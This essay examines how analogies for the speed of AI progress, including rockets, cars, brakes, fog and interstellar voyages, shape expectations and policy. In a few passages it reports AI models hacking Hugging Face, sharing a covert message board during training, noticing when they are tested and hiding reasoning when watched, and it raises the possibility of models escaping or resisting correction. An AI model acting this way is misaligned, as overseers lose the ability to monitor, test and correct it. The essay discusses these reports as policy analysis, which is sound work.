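# Analogies for the speed of AI progress and how they go out of date

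## How does a comparison shape what people expect of AI?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is hard to picture, so people usually convey its pace by comparing it with something familiar, such as a rocket, a car, a voyage to another star, an epidemic, or the steam engine. Such an analogy implies that AI progress resembles the familiar thing in certain respects, and that what is true of the familiar thing should also be true of AI. Some of these comparisons have led people to expect too little of AI, and others too much. Because AI systems keep changing, a comparison that fits well when someone coins it can also become misleading a year or two later.

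A comparison's effect on what people expect of AI depends largely on which familiar thing the speaker picks. An invented but recognisable example is "AI is a rocket that has already left the pad". Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on AI, used a car instead. He told a conference in Geneva that opponents of regulation "want a very fast car with no steering wheel" (Digital Journal, 2026).

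Both sentences describe something fast, but they lead readers to expect different things. Neither states those expectations, which readers infer from what they know of rockets and cars. After lift-off, a rocket gathers speed along a course that engineers chose beforehand, and no one aboard can stop to think. A reader who takes this comparison seriously will conclude that the time for deciding whether to go has passed. A car normally has a steering wheel, so if this one lacks it, somebody left it out and somebody could still fit it. The reader of Hinton's remark therefore expects that people can govern AI and may well ask why they don't.

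### Source, target and mapping

Most later work on how comparisons shape expectations starts from *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), in which Lakoff and Johnson argued that metaphor is part of thought and action as well as language. Their best-known example is argument as war. English speakers talk about attacking a position, defending a claim, and winning or losing an argument, and they also conduct arguments this way. In a culture that thought of argument as a dance, participants would aim for a balanced performance, and an outsider might not recognise this as arguing.

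A later essay, *The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor* (Lakoff, 1993), describes a metaphor as a mapping from a source domain, which is familiar, to a target domain, which the speaker uses the source to explain. The mapping is the set of correspondences between the two. When people speak of love as a journey, the lovers correspond to travellers, the relationship to their vehicle, their shared goals to destinations, and their difficulties to obstacles. A lover who says "we're stuck" therefore brings to mind the few options travellers have, without mentioning any of them: get the vehicle moving again, sit in it and go nowhere, or get out.

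Two people can compare AI to the same thing and still disagree, because they focus on different parts of it. According to Hinton, opponents of regulation treat unregulated AI as a car's accelerator and regulation as its brake, so any rule slows the car. Hinton instead compares regulation to the steering wheel, which determines where the car ends up and need not slow it. The two sides disagree about which part of the car regulation corresponds to, and knowing how cars work doesn't settle which is right.

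In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a rule for what listeners carry over from one thing to another in an analogy. She distinguished attributes, which belong to one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between objects (the planet revolves around the sun). Listeners drop most attributes and try to keep relations. When they hear that an atom is like the solar system, they infer that electrons revolve around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. Similarly, people who hear AI compared to a rocket don't infer that AI has a rocket's shape.

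Some relations carry over in an analogy better than others. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but when the atom is compared to the solar system, only "more massive" carries over to the nucleus. Gentner explains this by noting that mass, attraction, distance and orbit form a connected system, in which a change in one changes the rest, while heat is not part of that system. She called the preference for connected systems *systematicity*. It also applies to causes. Someone who hears that heat is like water will find the fact that water runs out of a punctured vessel far more useful than the fact that a vessel may have a lid, because the leak explains why a house loses warmth in winter.

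Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, calls what the listener adds in this way candidate inferences. These are facts connected to the shared system in the source but not yet present in the target, and the listener projects them onto the target. Experiments by Gentner and C. A. Clement support this. In two of the three, people read an analogy and then made predictions about an unfamiliar target. They predicted facts that followed from a matching system of causes and passed over equally plausible facts that stood alone.

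Candidate inferences may be false. Gentner lists three checks that a careful listener applies: the inference should fit the structure of the comparison, be consistent with what is known about the target, and bear on the practical goal, if there is one. The check against known facts matters most for AI, because those facts change every few months while the facts about rockets stay the same.

People tend to recall past cases that look like the present one and miss cases that share only its structure. In one study that Gentner describes, participants had to build a persuasive argument about a scenario that matched the plot of a film they had seen. 70% of them used the film when the scenario resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when only the deeper structure matched. If the same holds outside the laboratory, a speaker who wants to express the speed of AI progress will think of fast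 objects such as vehicles, whether or not their workings have anything in common with AI development.

Gentner's theory has stronger evidence than Lakoff and Johnson's. Lakoff and Johnson drew mainly on everyday expressions, and *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) reports that critics found their list of metaphors too intuitive, too centred on Western and English-speaking cultures, and insufficiently tested against large bodies of text. Experiments support Gentner's theory, though they used laboratory materials. Both theories explain how comparing AI to a rocket could lead a listener to a belief about AI. Experiments on framing can test whether such comparisons actually change listeners' minds.

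### Rate, distance and control

A comparison about speed can carry three claims.

- Rate: how fast AI is progressing, and whether the pace is steady, rising or falling.
- Distance: how far AI still has to go before it reaches some stated point, such as doing most of a skilled professional's work.
- Control: who, if anyone, can steer progress, slow it or stop it, and how quickly.

A car that travels at 100 kilometres an hour with 50 kilometres to go arrives in half an hour unless the driver brakes. Listeners prefer to carry over connected facts like these together from a comparison, so a speaker who compares AI to a car and means only that it is moving fast may leave an audience believing that AI will arrive soon and that nobody can prevent it.

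The rate of AI progress, the distance left and people's control over it each require separate evidence. Researchers can estimate the rate by testing successive systems on the same tasks. Estimating distance requires an agreed end point, and people who argue about AI often have different ones in mind. Control depends on what companies and governments are able and willing to do, which no one can learn by testing an AI system. A speaker can therefore be right about the rate but have no evidence about distance or control.

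Stone gives "AI race" as an example of a metaphor that stresses speed and obscures safety and ethics. The metaphor also implies that AI development has a finish line, so somebody must eventually win, and that each developer controls only its own pace, so whoever slows down loses. Either claim might be true, but an argument for or against regulation should state them openly and defend them.

People who ask for "guardrails", the usual word for safety measures, have accepted the direction of AI development, perhaps without noticing. A guardrail keeps travellers from going over the edge but doesn't change where the road leads. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* quotes the science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe replying to a headline in which the head of the AI company Anthropic warned that without guardrails AI could be on a dangerous path. If the path is dangerous, Stilgoe asked, shouldn't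 we move to a different one?

### Measures of pace

To check claims about rate and distance one needs quantities, and four terms come up repeatedly.

*Capability* means what AI systems can do, and *diffusion* means how widely and deeply people use them. Suppose in January a system can do 40 of the 100 routine tasks in an accountancy office, and 10 in 100 offices use it. By December a new version can do 80 of the tasks, and 12 in 100 offices use it. Capability has doubled while diffusion has grown by a fifth. A rocket might be a fair comparison for the growth in capability, but not for the growth in diffusion. Many disputes about the speed of AI arise because some people mean capability and others mean diffusion.

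*Doubling time* is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. A quantity that starts at Q₀ and has doubling time T reaches Q₀ × 2^(t/T) after time t. A quantity that starts at 1 reaches 16 after two years if its doubling time is six months, but 64 if its doubling time is four months, so a modest error in T leads to a large error in the result.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks and measures each task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. If a model completes half of the tasks that take a person two hours and 80% of those that take half an hour, its 50% horizon is about two hours and its 80% horizon is about thirty minutes. The model itself may need only minutes for a two-hour task.

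Ethan Mollick, who writes about working with AI, says in One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) that the time horizon on METR's test went from four minutes to 17 hours in eight doublings. These figures are consistent, since 4 minutes × 2⁸ is 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. The doubling time depends on the start and end dates chosen, and is three months if the eight doublings took two years or four and a half months if they took three.

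People who think of AI progress as travel along a road can also misjudge how soon it will reach a given point. Suppose AI models can handle one-hour tasks, and the length of task they can handle doubles every four months. They are only about 3% of the way to 32-hour tasks, but if the doubling continues, they will get there in five doublings, or 20 months. Four months before that, they will still be only halfway. Someone who assumed a steady pace would badly overestimate the time left until almost the end.

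Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon figures overstate what AI can do in real work, because benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, while real jobs are messier. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks that AI completes are much shorter than forecasts built on METR's chart imply. His criticism concerns capability, so it would hold even if every employee at those companies used AI all day. It implies that a comparison drawn from METR's chart describes the rate of progress on tasks with clear pass-or-fail results, and that extending it to work in general requires further argument.

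### Analogies in law and policy

Comparisons affect more than individual listeners. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023) and sorted them by the aspect of AI each highlights.

| Theme | Aspect of AI | Example | What it directs policymakers towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Black box | Opacity, loss of human control |
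| Operation | How AI works | Pattern-matcher, "stochastic parrot" | Bias, mimicry, fundamental limits |
| Relation | How people stand to AI | Tool | Reliability and engineering |
| Function | How people use AI | Strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Development races between states, proliferation |
| Impact | Side effects of AI | Pollutant of society | Damage to the quality of information |

None of the 55 comparisons is about speed itself, but several make a claim about distance or control. Calling AI a trick or mere hype suggests that there are hidden barriers to progress, and so a long way left to go. Calling a system a "black box" can make it seem impossible to change, which is a claim about control. Calling AI the "new electricity" draws attention to its use across every industry, so it concerns AI's spread more than its capability.

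Maas says that analogies act at five stages of policymaking. First, they affect which inventions engineers and investors support. Some scholars argue that the phrase "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers interested in electric vehicles in the early 2000s, after General Motors cancelled its electric car. Next, analogies affect which academic fields study a technology's impacts, and then which of those impacts reach the regulatory agenda. They then frame policymakers' options. An official who thinks of AI as a product will turn to product-safety law, which may miss risks that arise during development. Finally, they guide legislators and judges. A US court might shield a chatbot's maker from liability for what the chatbot writes if it likens the chatbot to a search engine, but might not if it sees the chatbot as a creator of content.

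His clearest case of an analogy with consequences is "cyberspace". For more than a decade the US military treated computer networks as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. According to the Institute for Law & AI review, this enlarged the military's role in cybersecurity, supported the creation of US Cyber Command, and influenced how lawyers applied international law to operations on computer networks. People also called these networks the "information superhighway", which suggests commerce, public funding and federal regulation. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* makes the slightly more cautious claim that the term "cyberspace" helped to justify the military's involvement. That caution is sensible, because the armed forces had their own reasons to want a cyber command, and it is unclear from this case what they would have built under another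 name.

Maas holds that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less tenuous and more or less suited to a purpose. That is reasonable for "black box" or "tool", but too lenient for comparisons about speed, because a claim about rate or distance can turn out false. One of his own examples involves a similar failure. US export controls in the 1990s treated computing as far more static than it was, setting thresholds for a "high-performance computer" that stayed fixed as computers got faster. The thresholds were a legal definition, not an analogy, but a comparison about AI's speed can go out of date in the same way.

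## What do rockets and cars say about speed and control?

People who argue about the pace of AI take much of their vocabulary from rockets and cars, including "takeoff", "launch", "throttle", "brakes" and "speed limit", often without noticing that they are making a comparison. "Takeoff" has become a technical term, and its meaning has changed over the past decade.

### Takeoff

In its older sense, a takeoff is the transition from AI roughly as capable as a person to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. In a fast takeoff, an AI that could improve its own design would become better at improving it, and might reach superintelligence before anyone had decided what to do. An aircraft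 leaving the runway is a good analogy for this because its takeoff is short, everyone can tell when it happens, and airline pilots calculate beforehand a speed above which they must continue the takeoff.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, objects to measuring takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, because people disagree about what counts as human-level AI and it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence is without naming things it could do. She therefore measures takeoff by its effect on physical technology. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the average rate of the past 20 years, those fields would make in each calendar year. Cotra describes three answers.

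| View | What happens to AI | What happens to physical technology |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | AI improves its own software and within months far surpasses people | Little at first, then centuries of progress in months, weeks or days |
| Slow takeoff | AI improves AI, but only as machines take over the physical work behind it as well | Earlier and more gradual gains, then an unrecognisable world within years |
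| No takeoff | AI does scientists' work without changing much else | Modestly faster progress, or just enough to avoid stagnation |

The meaning of "slow" has changed along with the definition. Cotra's slow takeoff lasts years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 that a takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Someone who pictures gradual growth when an expert predicts a slow takeoff may have completely misunderstood the prediction.

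Cotra thinks that this one quantity lies behind many disputes about AI policy. Suppose, for example, that one country is six months ahead of another. If physical technology advances each calendar year by as much as it would have in 100 years at the old pace, the lead is worth 50 years of weapons development. If it advances by only a year and a half, the lead is worth nine months. A country with a 50-year lead could perhaps impose its will on everyone else, while a nine-month lead looks like ordinary rivalry.

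Her definition also drops the word's suggestion that people can see a takeoff happen. On the fast view, software improves for months while physical technology hardly changes, so a bystander would notice nothing until very late. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Technologik also separates faster model improvement from the wider effects on society, and suspects that better models will remove fewer of the obstacles to those effects than people assume. In the terms used earlier, capability could take off without diffusion speeding up.

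### "The takeoff has started"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) with the sentence "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can return. Both images imply that we can no longer turn back.

Altman's evidence is about the rate of progress. Scientists told him that they were two or three times more productive than before AI. AI tools were helping researchers build better AI, and revenue from AI was paying for more data centres. All this could be true, and progress could be very fast, without anyone having lost the ability to stop. He also writes that society has yet to decide on broad limits for how people may use these systems, a decision that would make little sense beyond a real event horizon.

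Later in the essay he describes progress as one smooth curve that looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back. This is correct for exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every six months, for example, will quadruple over the next year from any point on the curve. But an exponential curve has no distinct point where takeoff begins, so if progress really follows one, 2025 is no better a start date than 2015.

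Fortune (2025) interpreted the event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and suggested that new research might prove Altman right. Altman had been more careful. He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the process in which each AI system builds a better successor, and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code with no human help. Fortune's reading is still natural, since self-improvement drives a takeoff in the older sense of the word. By Cotra's measure no takeoff had begun, and Altman noted that robots were not yet walking the streets and that people still could not easily go to space.

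Altman expected the experience to feel "impressive but manageable". Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be. The smooth curve can't settle their disagreement, because smooth growth can still be too fast for people to adapt to. Noahpinion reports that by the summer of 2026 Altman had told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". If pacing development is possible, the event horizon was the wrong image.

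### Aiming a rocket and switching it off

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a rocket analogy to make a point about control that has little to do with speed. His dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) is set in a world where people want to fly to the Moon but have not worked out the mathematics of gravity and orbits. One speaker, Beth, explains that nobody yet knows how to point a rocket so that it ends up there. Her institute studies idealised questions, such as how fast a cannonball would have to fly to circle the Earth for ever. When the other speaker, Alfonso, asks what this has to do with real rockets, Beth answers that people who can't solve the simple case lack concepts they will need for the hard one.

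The rocket stands for a very capable AI, and aiming it stands for alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. In this analogy, a stronger engine doesn't help with aiming, and delay helps only if researchers use the time to work out the theory.

Real rockets support the argument less than they may seem to. Engineers steer them after launch, the Apollo crews corrected their course on the way to the Moon, and safety officers on the ground can destroy a rocket that strays. AI companies, too, release one model after another and repair faults as they find them. Yudkowsky's comparison works only if some AI can't be corrected after launch. He believes this because he expects a sufficiently capable AI to resist correction, but that expectation needs its own argument, since the comparison with rockets doesn't support it.

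Another rocket analogy sometimes used in discussions of AI risk comes from an urban legend. A man straps a solid-fuel booster, the kind that helps heavy aircraft take off, to his car, lights it and hits a cliff. The booster can't be turned off and burns until its fuel is gone. It has no intent to kill him, but he dies anyway. He knows where he is pointing, so Yudkowsky's remedy of better theory about aiming would not have saved him. He needed a way to shut the booster down, or the sense not to light it.

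Training an AI model uses enormous numbers of chips for weeks or months, and the company can switch them off, so it is not much like lighting a booster. The comparison fits better once a model is running on machines that its makers don't control. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers and global problems, warns that hackers could steal a dangerous model or that the model might try to escape.

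An off switch also helps only people who know they need it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi describes how OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board. OpenAI discovered this only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI could have stopped the training at any point in those months, but it didn't know it should.

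### Brakes, throttles and pacing

By 2026, the car had become the usual analogy in arguments about whether to slow AI down. In June, Anthropic called on the industry to develop a "brake pedal", MacDailyNews reported in *Anthropic urges AI industry to develop ‘brake pedal’ as self-improving systems approach* (2026). The outlet scornfully predicted that nothing would be paused and said the companies had realized late that their car had only an accelerator.

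*We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post from August, makes a milder request, to "pull back on the throttle a bit" so that society has time to adapt. A driver who eases off the throttle keeps moving and may even keep gaining speed, though less quickly. The main proposal of that summer was closer to this than to braking.

Staff at AI companies signed the proposal, an open letter called Pacing the Frontier, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it. In Noahpinion's reading, the letter rests on three claims: that the leading companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that building the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. As Zvi stresses, the signers wanted the ability to pace development later, whereas supporters of a pause want to stop it now.

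Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher whom Zvi quotes, used a car to explain the difference between pausing and pacing. Pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means holding off on attaching a giant rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until somebody can turn the engine off. He added that nobody should disable the brakes either. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the letter, said the slowdown he had in mind was temporary and would still leave progress much faster than it is today.

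"Slowing down" here means limiting acceleration. Opponents who hear "brakes" imagine losing the medicines and better software they already expect, and Zvi thinks this accounts for most of the quarrel. In his view, the letter's opponents want AI to go fast by historical standards, and most of its signers want it to go at least that fast. The two camps disagree about whether the rocket engine exists.

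Samuel Hammond, another supporter of pacing, expects that if AI took over all AI research, gains like those that now take three to six months would arrive at least every 24 hours. That is a speed-up of about 90 to 180 times, a range that includes Eth's jump from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, which is a speed-up of about 154 times. The agreement may be accidental, and neither number is a measurement. Hammond also fitted a straight line to the shrinking gaps between model releases and projected a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027, though he doubted that a daily release would make sense. Such a line must eventually reach zero and then turn negative, so it can't show where the trend ends.

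Hammond's argument for control doesn't depend on the exact figure. While people do most of the research, they work slowly enough to leave time between models for researchers to test the last one and for other companies to repair their defences. Automation would remove that time. By pacing, Hammond means deliberately restoring some of it.

### Who can use the brake?

MacDailyNews's prediction was proved wrong about two months later. OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and 80,000 Hours reports that the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks while it tightened security and ran more tests. Anthropic announced in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after more trouble with its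 agents, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

AI development therefore has brakes, and comparisons that deny this are out of date. The harder problem is how long a company can keep braking. 80,000 Hours argues that every week a company holds back lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers with a better model. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. *We Should Slow Down* lists debt as another pressure, since the companies have to justify what investors have paid.

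How far a company falls behind during a pause also depends on how fast its rivals are moving. Today a company that stops for a month falls about a month behind. If a rival had automated its research and was working at five times today's speed, the same pause would put the company behind by five months of progress at today's rate, and by more if the rival was still speeding up. A company that expects this has a reason to brake early, when it would lose less ground, but also a reason to fear that its rival won't brake.

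Hammond calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both stopped. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. He thinks continuing has become so dangerous that it is irrational even for a company acting alone, and that if one company stopped, others could follow more easily. Suppose staying in front is worth 10 to a company and a disaster is worth -100. Whatever its rivals do, the company will carry on if its own work adds less than a 10% chance of disaster and stop if it adds more, in which case the dilemma disappears. Irving and Hammond can therefore agree on how the incentives work and differ only over the size of the danger. Zvi did not yet agree with Irving, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

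Politicians have also called for a brake on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand a pause, quoting each company's promise to stop if its systems became too dangerous to control. Anthropic's promise, made in 2023, was no longer in force because the company had dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, as Semafor reported. Promises like these act as a brake only as long as the company chooses to keep them.

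### Speed limits

A rule that binds every company would avoid the problem of which one slows down first, and 80,000 Hours compares two kinds. One is a checkpoint, which it explains with a skyscraper instead of a car. The builders may work as fast as they like, but must prove the building is safe before they add more floors. The other is a speed limit, most obviously a cap on the computing power a company may use to train one model. Governments would raise the cap slowly.

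Police can measure a car's speed directly, but nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. A limit on computing power is more like a limit on fuel, and engineers can build an engine that goes further on the same amount. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly using a fraction of the computing power. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given result every year, the effective size of the largest training run could still double every year under a fixed limit. To hold progress steady, a government would have to halve the limit every year.

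Checkpoints avoid that difficulty but need reliable safety tests, just as a driver who brakes only when the dashboard shows a fault needs a reliable dashboard. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

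### Can slower be faster?

Some people who want AI to arrive quickly also favour restraint. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", a play on a military saying about doing things carefully the first time. The columnist John Thornhill argues in *Going faster will only slow AI down* that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could set off a furious public backlash, and governments would overreact.

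Thornhill's argument is plausible, but it depends on two quantities that the slogan leaves out. A driver with 300 kilometres to go saves half an hour by travelling at 120 kilometres an hour instead of 100. If a crash would delay the driver by five hours, the higher speed still saves time on average as long as it raises the chance of crashing by less than 10 percentage points. For AI, nobody has good estimates of how much a faster pace raises the risk of disaster, or of how long the reaction to a disaster would hold development back.

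There is also a respectable argument against slowing down. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* lists among the common objections to a slowdown the view that faster progress now would be smoother, or would force progress to be slower later. It also mentions the idea that safety researchers work best just before dangerous systems arrive, when they have something realistic to study. Both sides want a smooth ride, but they disagree about whether to accelerate or brake to get it.

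### The man with the red flag

Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who sits on Meta's board, has compared resistance to AI with Britain's red flag laws, which required a man with a red flag to walk in front of a motor vehicle. The comparison implies that AI is harmless and that later generations will laugh at attempts to regulate it.

The economist John Quiggin answered on the blog Crooked Timber by going through the history. Parliament passed the laws because of steam traction engines, which might frighten horses. It dropped the flag in 1878, some years before Karl Benz built the first petrol car, so the flag can hardly have held back the car industry. It repealed the rest in 1896, when England had at most a few dozen cars. Quiggin's dates make his case look slightly stronger than it is, though. After 1878 the law still required someone to walk ahead, and a limit of 4 miles an hour stood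 until 1896, so the first British motorists did drive under rules made for traction engines.

The later speed limits matter more for the comparison. Parliament replaced the old law with a limit of 14 miles an hour and soon raised it to 20. Drivers largely ignored the limit, and Parliament abolished it in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70% of them pedestrians and cyclists, though barely one household in ten owned a car. A limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas began in 1935, and this time the police enforced it, with more than 75,000 speeding fines in the first full year. Deaths fell by more than 10% in the first year. Compulsory driving tests also began in 1935, so the speed limit may not explain the whole drop.

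Britain now has fewer than 2,000 road deaths a year, and deaths per kilometre travelled have fallen by around 99%. Quiggin attributes this to decades of measures, including roundabouts, safer cars and better medical care. He finds a similar pattern in Australia, where the state of Victoria made seat belts compulsory in 1970 and cut deaths by 13% in one year. Australian road deaths have since fallen from nearly 4,000 a year to just over 1,300, even though there are more people and more cars on the roads.

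Quiggin's history is a good reply to Andreessen. The car survived regulation and became essential to modern life, and the years when Britain came closest to Andreessen's ideal were among the deadliest on its roads. The history also counts somewhat against Thornhill, because the backlash of the 1930s produced sensible rules and did no lasting damage to motoring. But it is reassuring for reasons that may not apply to AI. Legislators had time to get the rules wrong and then correct them. Britain took 39 years to go from repealing the red flag laws to enforcing a speed limit, the harm came visibly, one crash at a time, and a 1935 car was recognisably the same kind of thing as a 1931 car.

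### Hinton's fog

How long they can safely wait depends on how far ahead anyone can see. In a June 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, which Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* introduces, Geoffrey Hinton said that predicting something that grows exponentially is like looking into fog. Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* gives his estimate of the visible range as "maybe one or two years", after which "you have no idea". He said only that AI may be growing exponentially. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting*, he supports the comparison by saying that nobody ten years earlier would have predicted the AI of 2026, and that we are equally unable to predict what happens ten years from now.

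Hinton explained the fog analogy in a lecture called "The fog of progress", part of his 2012 online course on neural networks. Fog removes a fixed fraction of the light for every unit of distance. If half is lost every 50 metres, the share that gets through after *d* metres is 2^(−d/50), which leaves a quarter at 100 metres and about a thousandth at 500. A car's tail lamps look 100 times dimmer at 500 metres than at 50 in clear air, and about 51,000 times dimmer in this fog. A driver who judges by how well nearby lamps show up will therefore wrongly expect to see the distant car.

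Forecasts of exponential growth go wrong in the same way, because a small uncertainty about the rate hardly matters over one year but outweighs everything else over ten. If one forecaster assumes the six-month doubling time from the earlier example and another assumes the four-month one, their forecasts differ only by a factor of two after one year. After ten years, the first expects 20 doublings and the second 30, a difference of a factor of 1,024. The ratio between the forecasts doubles every year, just as the light halves every 50 metres.

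Altman's essay follows this pattern. He predicted that 2026 would bring systems that could work out new insights, and by the middle of that year Hinton was citing AI's progress on open conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. For 2035, Altman listed only things that might happen, including the start of space colonisation. Both men agree that growth is exponential and that people can foresee little of the 2030s, but Altman concludes that people will adapt as they go, while Hinton concludes that they should be worried.

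The fog analogy is misleading in that fog hides everything at a given distance equally, while some features of the future are easier to predict than others. A forecaster may have no idea what AI will do in 2036 and still be fairly confident that companies will want to make money from it. Forecasters also see fewer years ahead if progress speeds up. Someone who can see four doublings ahead has two years' warning when the doubling time is six months, but only one year when it is three months.

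Careful drivers in fog go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. An AI company can halt a training run within days, so it might manage with a short view if its tests reveal the danger. Governments need much longer to pass a law and make it work. If Hinton is right about how far ahead we can see, a government that waits until it can see the danger clearly has a year or two left to do that.

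## What does interstellar travel say about when to start?

Comparisons between AI and interstellar travel concern whether to set out now or wait for faster transport. In A. E. van Vogt's short story "Far Centaurus" (1944), a crew spends 500 years flying to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, and finds it already settled by people who left Earth later in much faster ships.

As long as ships keep improving, any crew risks being overtaken by a later, faster ship. Each generation then has a reason to leave the voyage to the next, and perhaps nobody ever goes. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this the incentive trap. He also found that it can be avoided, because for a given rate of improvement, one departure date gets a crew to its destination before anyone who leaves earlier or later.

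### The best departure date

Kennedy's example is Barnard's Star, six light years away. At 150 kilometres a second, about ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe near Pluto, the trip would take 12,000 years. Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, quotes his simplest calculation. If the available speed doubles every 100 years, a crew that waits 690 years will have a ship about 120 times faster. The crew can make the trip in 100 years and arrive 790 years from now. Waiting longer would shorten the trip further, but after a certain date each extra year of waiting saves less than a year of travel.

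A little calculus finds that date. Suppose a trip that begins today takes T₀ years, and the available speed grows continuously at rate r, so that after t years ships are e^(rt) times faster. A crew that leaves after t years travels for T₀·e^(−rt) years. Counting from today, it arrives after

t + T₀·e^(−rt) years.

One more year of waiting adds a year to the first term and takes roughly r·T₀·e^(−rt) years off the second. The best date is the one at which the gain and the loss are equal, so r·T₀·e^(−rt) = 1. Solving for t gives a wait of

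t = ln(r·T₀)/r years,

after which the trip itself takes exactly 1/r years. The length of that trip depends only on how fast ships improve. A star twice as far away calls for a longer wait, by one doubling time, but the crew spends just as long on board.

Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's main result that, with growth of about 1.4% a year, the best plan is to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145. The formula matches these figures only if speed grows at half that rate. A ship's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so if the energy available for a ship grows by 1.4% a year, its speed grows by only about 0.7%. The formula then gives a wait of 636 years and a trip of 144.

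The halving is easy to miss. A later paper, *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017), describes the 1.4% as growth in speed and gives Kennedy's minimum as 712 years. But if speed grew by 1.4% a year, a crew facing a 12,000-year trip could arrive in about 440 years.

Some readers of Centauri Dreams thought Kennedy was recommending delay for its own sake, and one repeated the old joke that Columbus should have waited for the jet airliner. Kennedy replied in the comments that they had missed the point, because his calculation also gives a date after which waiting is a mistake. Groups racing to settle a planet would need to know that date, since one that left at the wrong time could arrive last.

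### Trips too short to wait for

The formula also shows why Columbus was right to go. If T₀ is less than 1/r, the best wait is negative, so the best time to leave has already passed and the crew should go now. Columbus needed about ten weeks to cross the Atlantic. With speed doubling every century, only journeys of more than 144 years would have been worth delaying.

Heller calls this threshold the incentive travel time. It equals the doubling time divided by ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times. To estimate it, he compared the Penydarren steam locomotive of 1804, which moved at about one metre a second, with the Voyager 1 probe, which was leaving the solar system in 2015 at about 17,000 metres a second. Speed doubled 14 times in those 211 years, or once every 15 years, which is growth of 4.72% a year. Anyone who can reach a star in less than about 22 years therefore gains nothing by waiting.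 If the trip would take 100 years today, a crew will arrive soonest by waiting 33 years, and will get there 55 years from now.

Speed can't keep doubling as it approaches the speed of light, so Heller repeated the calculation with growing energy instead of growing speed. A probe to Alpha Centauri should leave as soon as it can travel at 19.6% of the speed of light. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to push tiny probes through space with lasers, aims for 20%.

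The weak point is the growth rate. Readers of Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) objected that horses outran the first locomotives, and that spacecraft have hardly become faster since the 1960s. One pointed out that Voyager's speed should be dated to the 1970s, when it was launched, rather than 2015. Moving it to 1977 gives a doubling time of about 12 years until then, and almost no growth for the next four decades. Someone who had trusted the trend in 1977 would have expected probes nearly ten times faster by 2017. Heller says such growth rates are hard to determine, and he doesn't claim the trend will continue.

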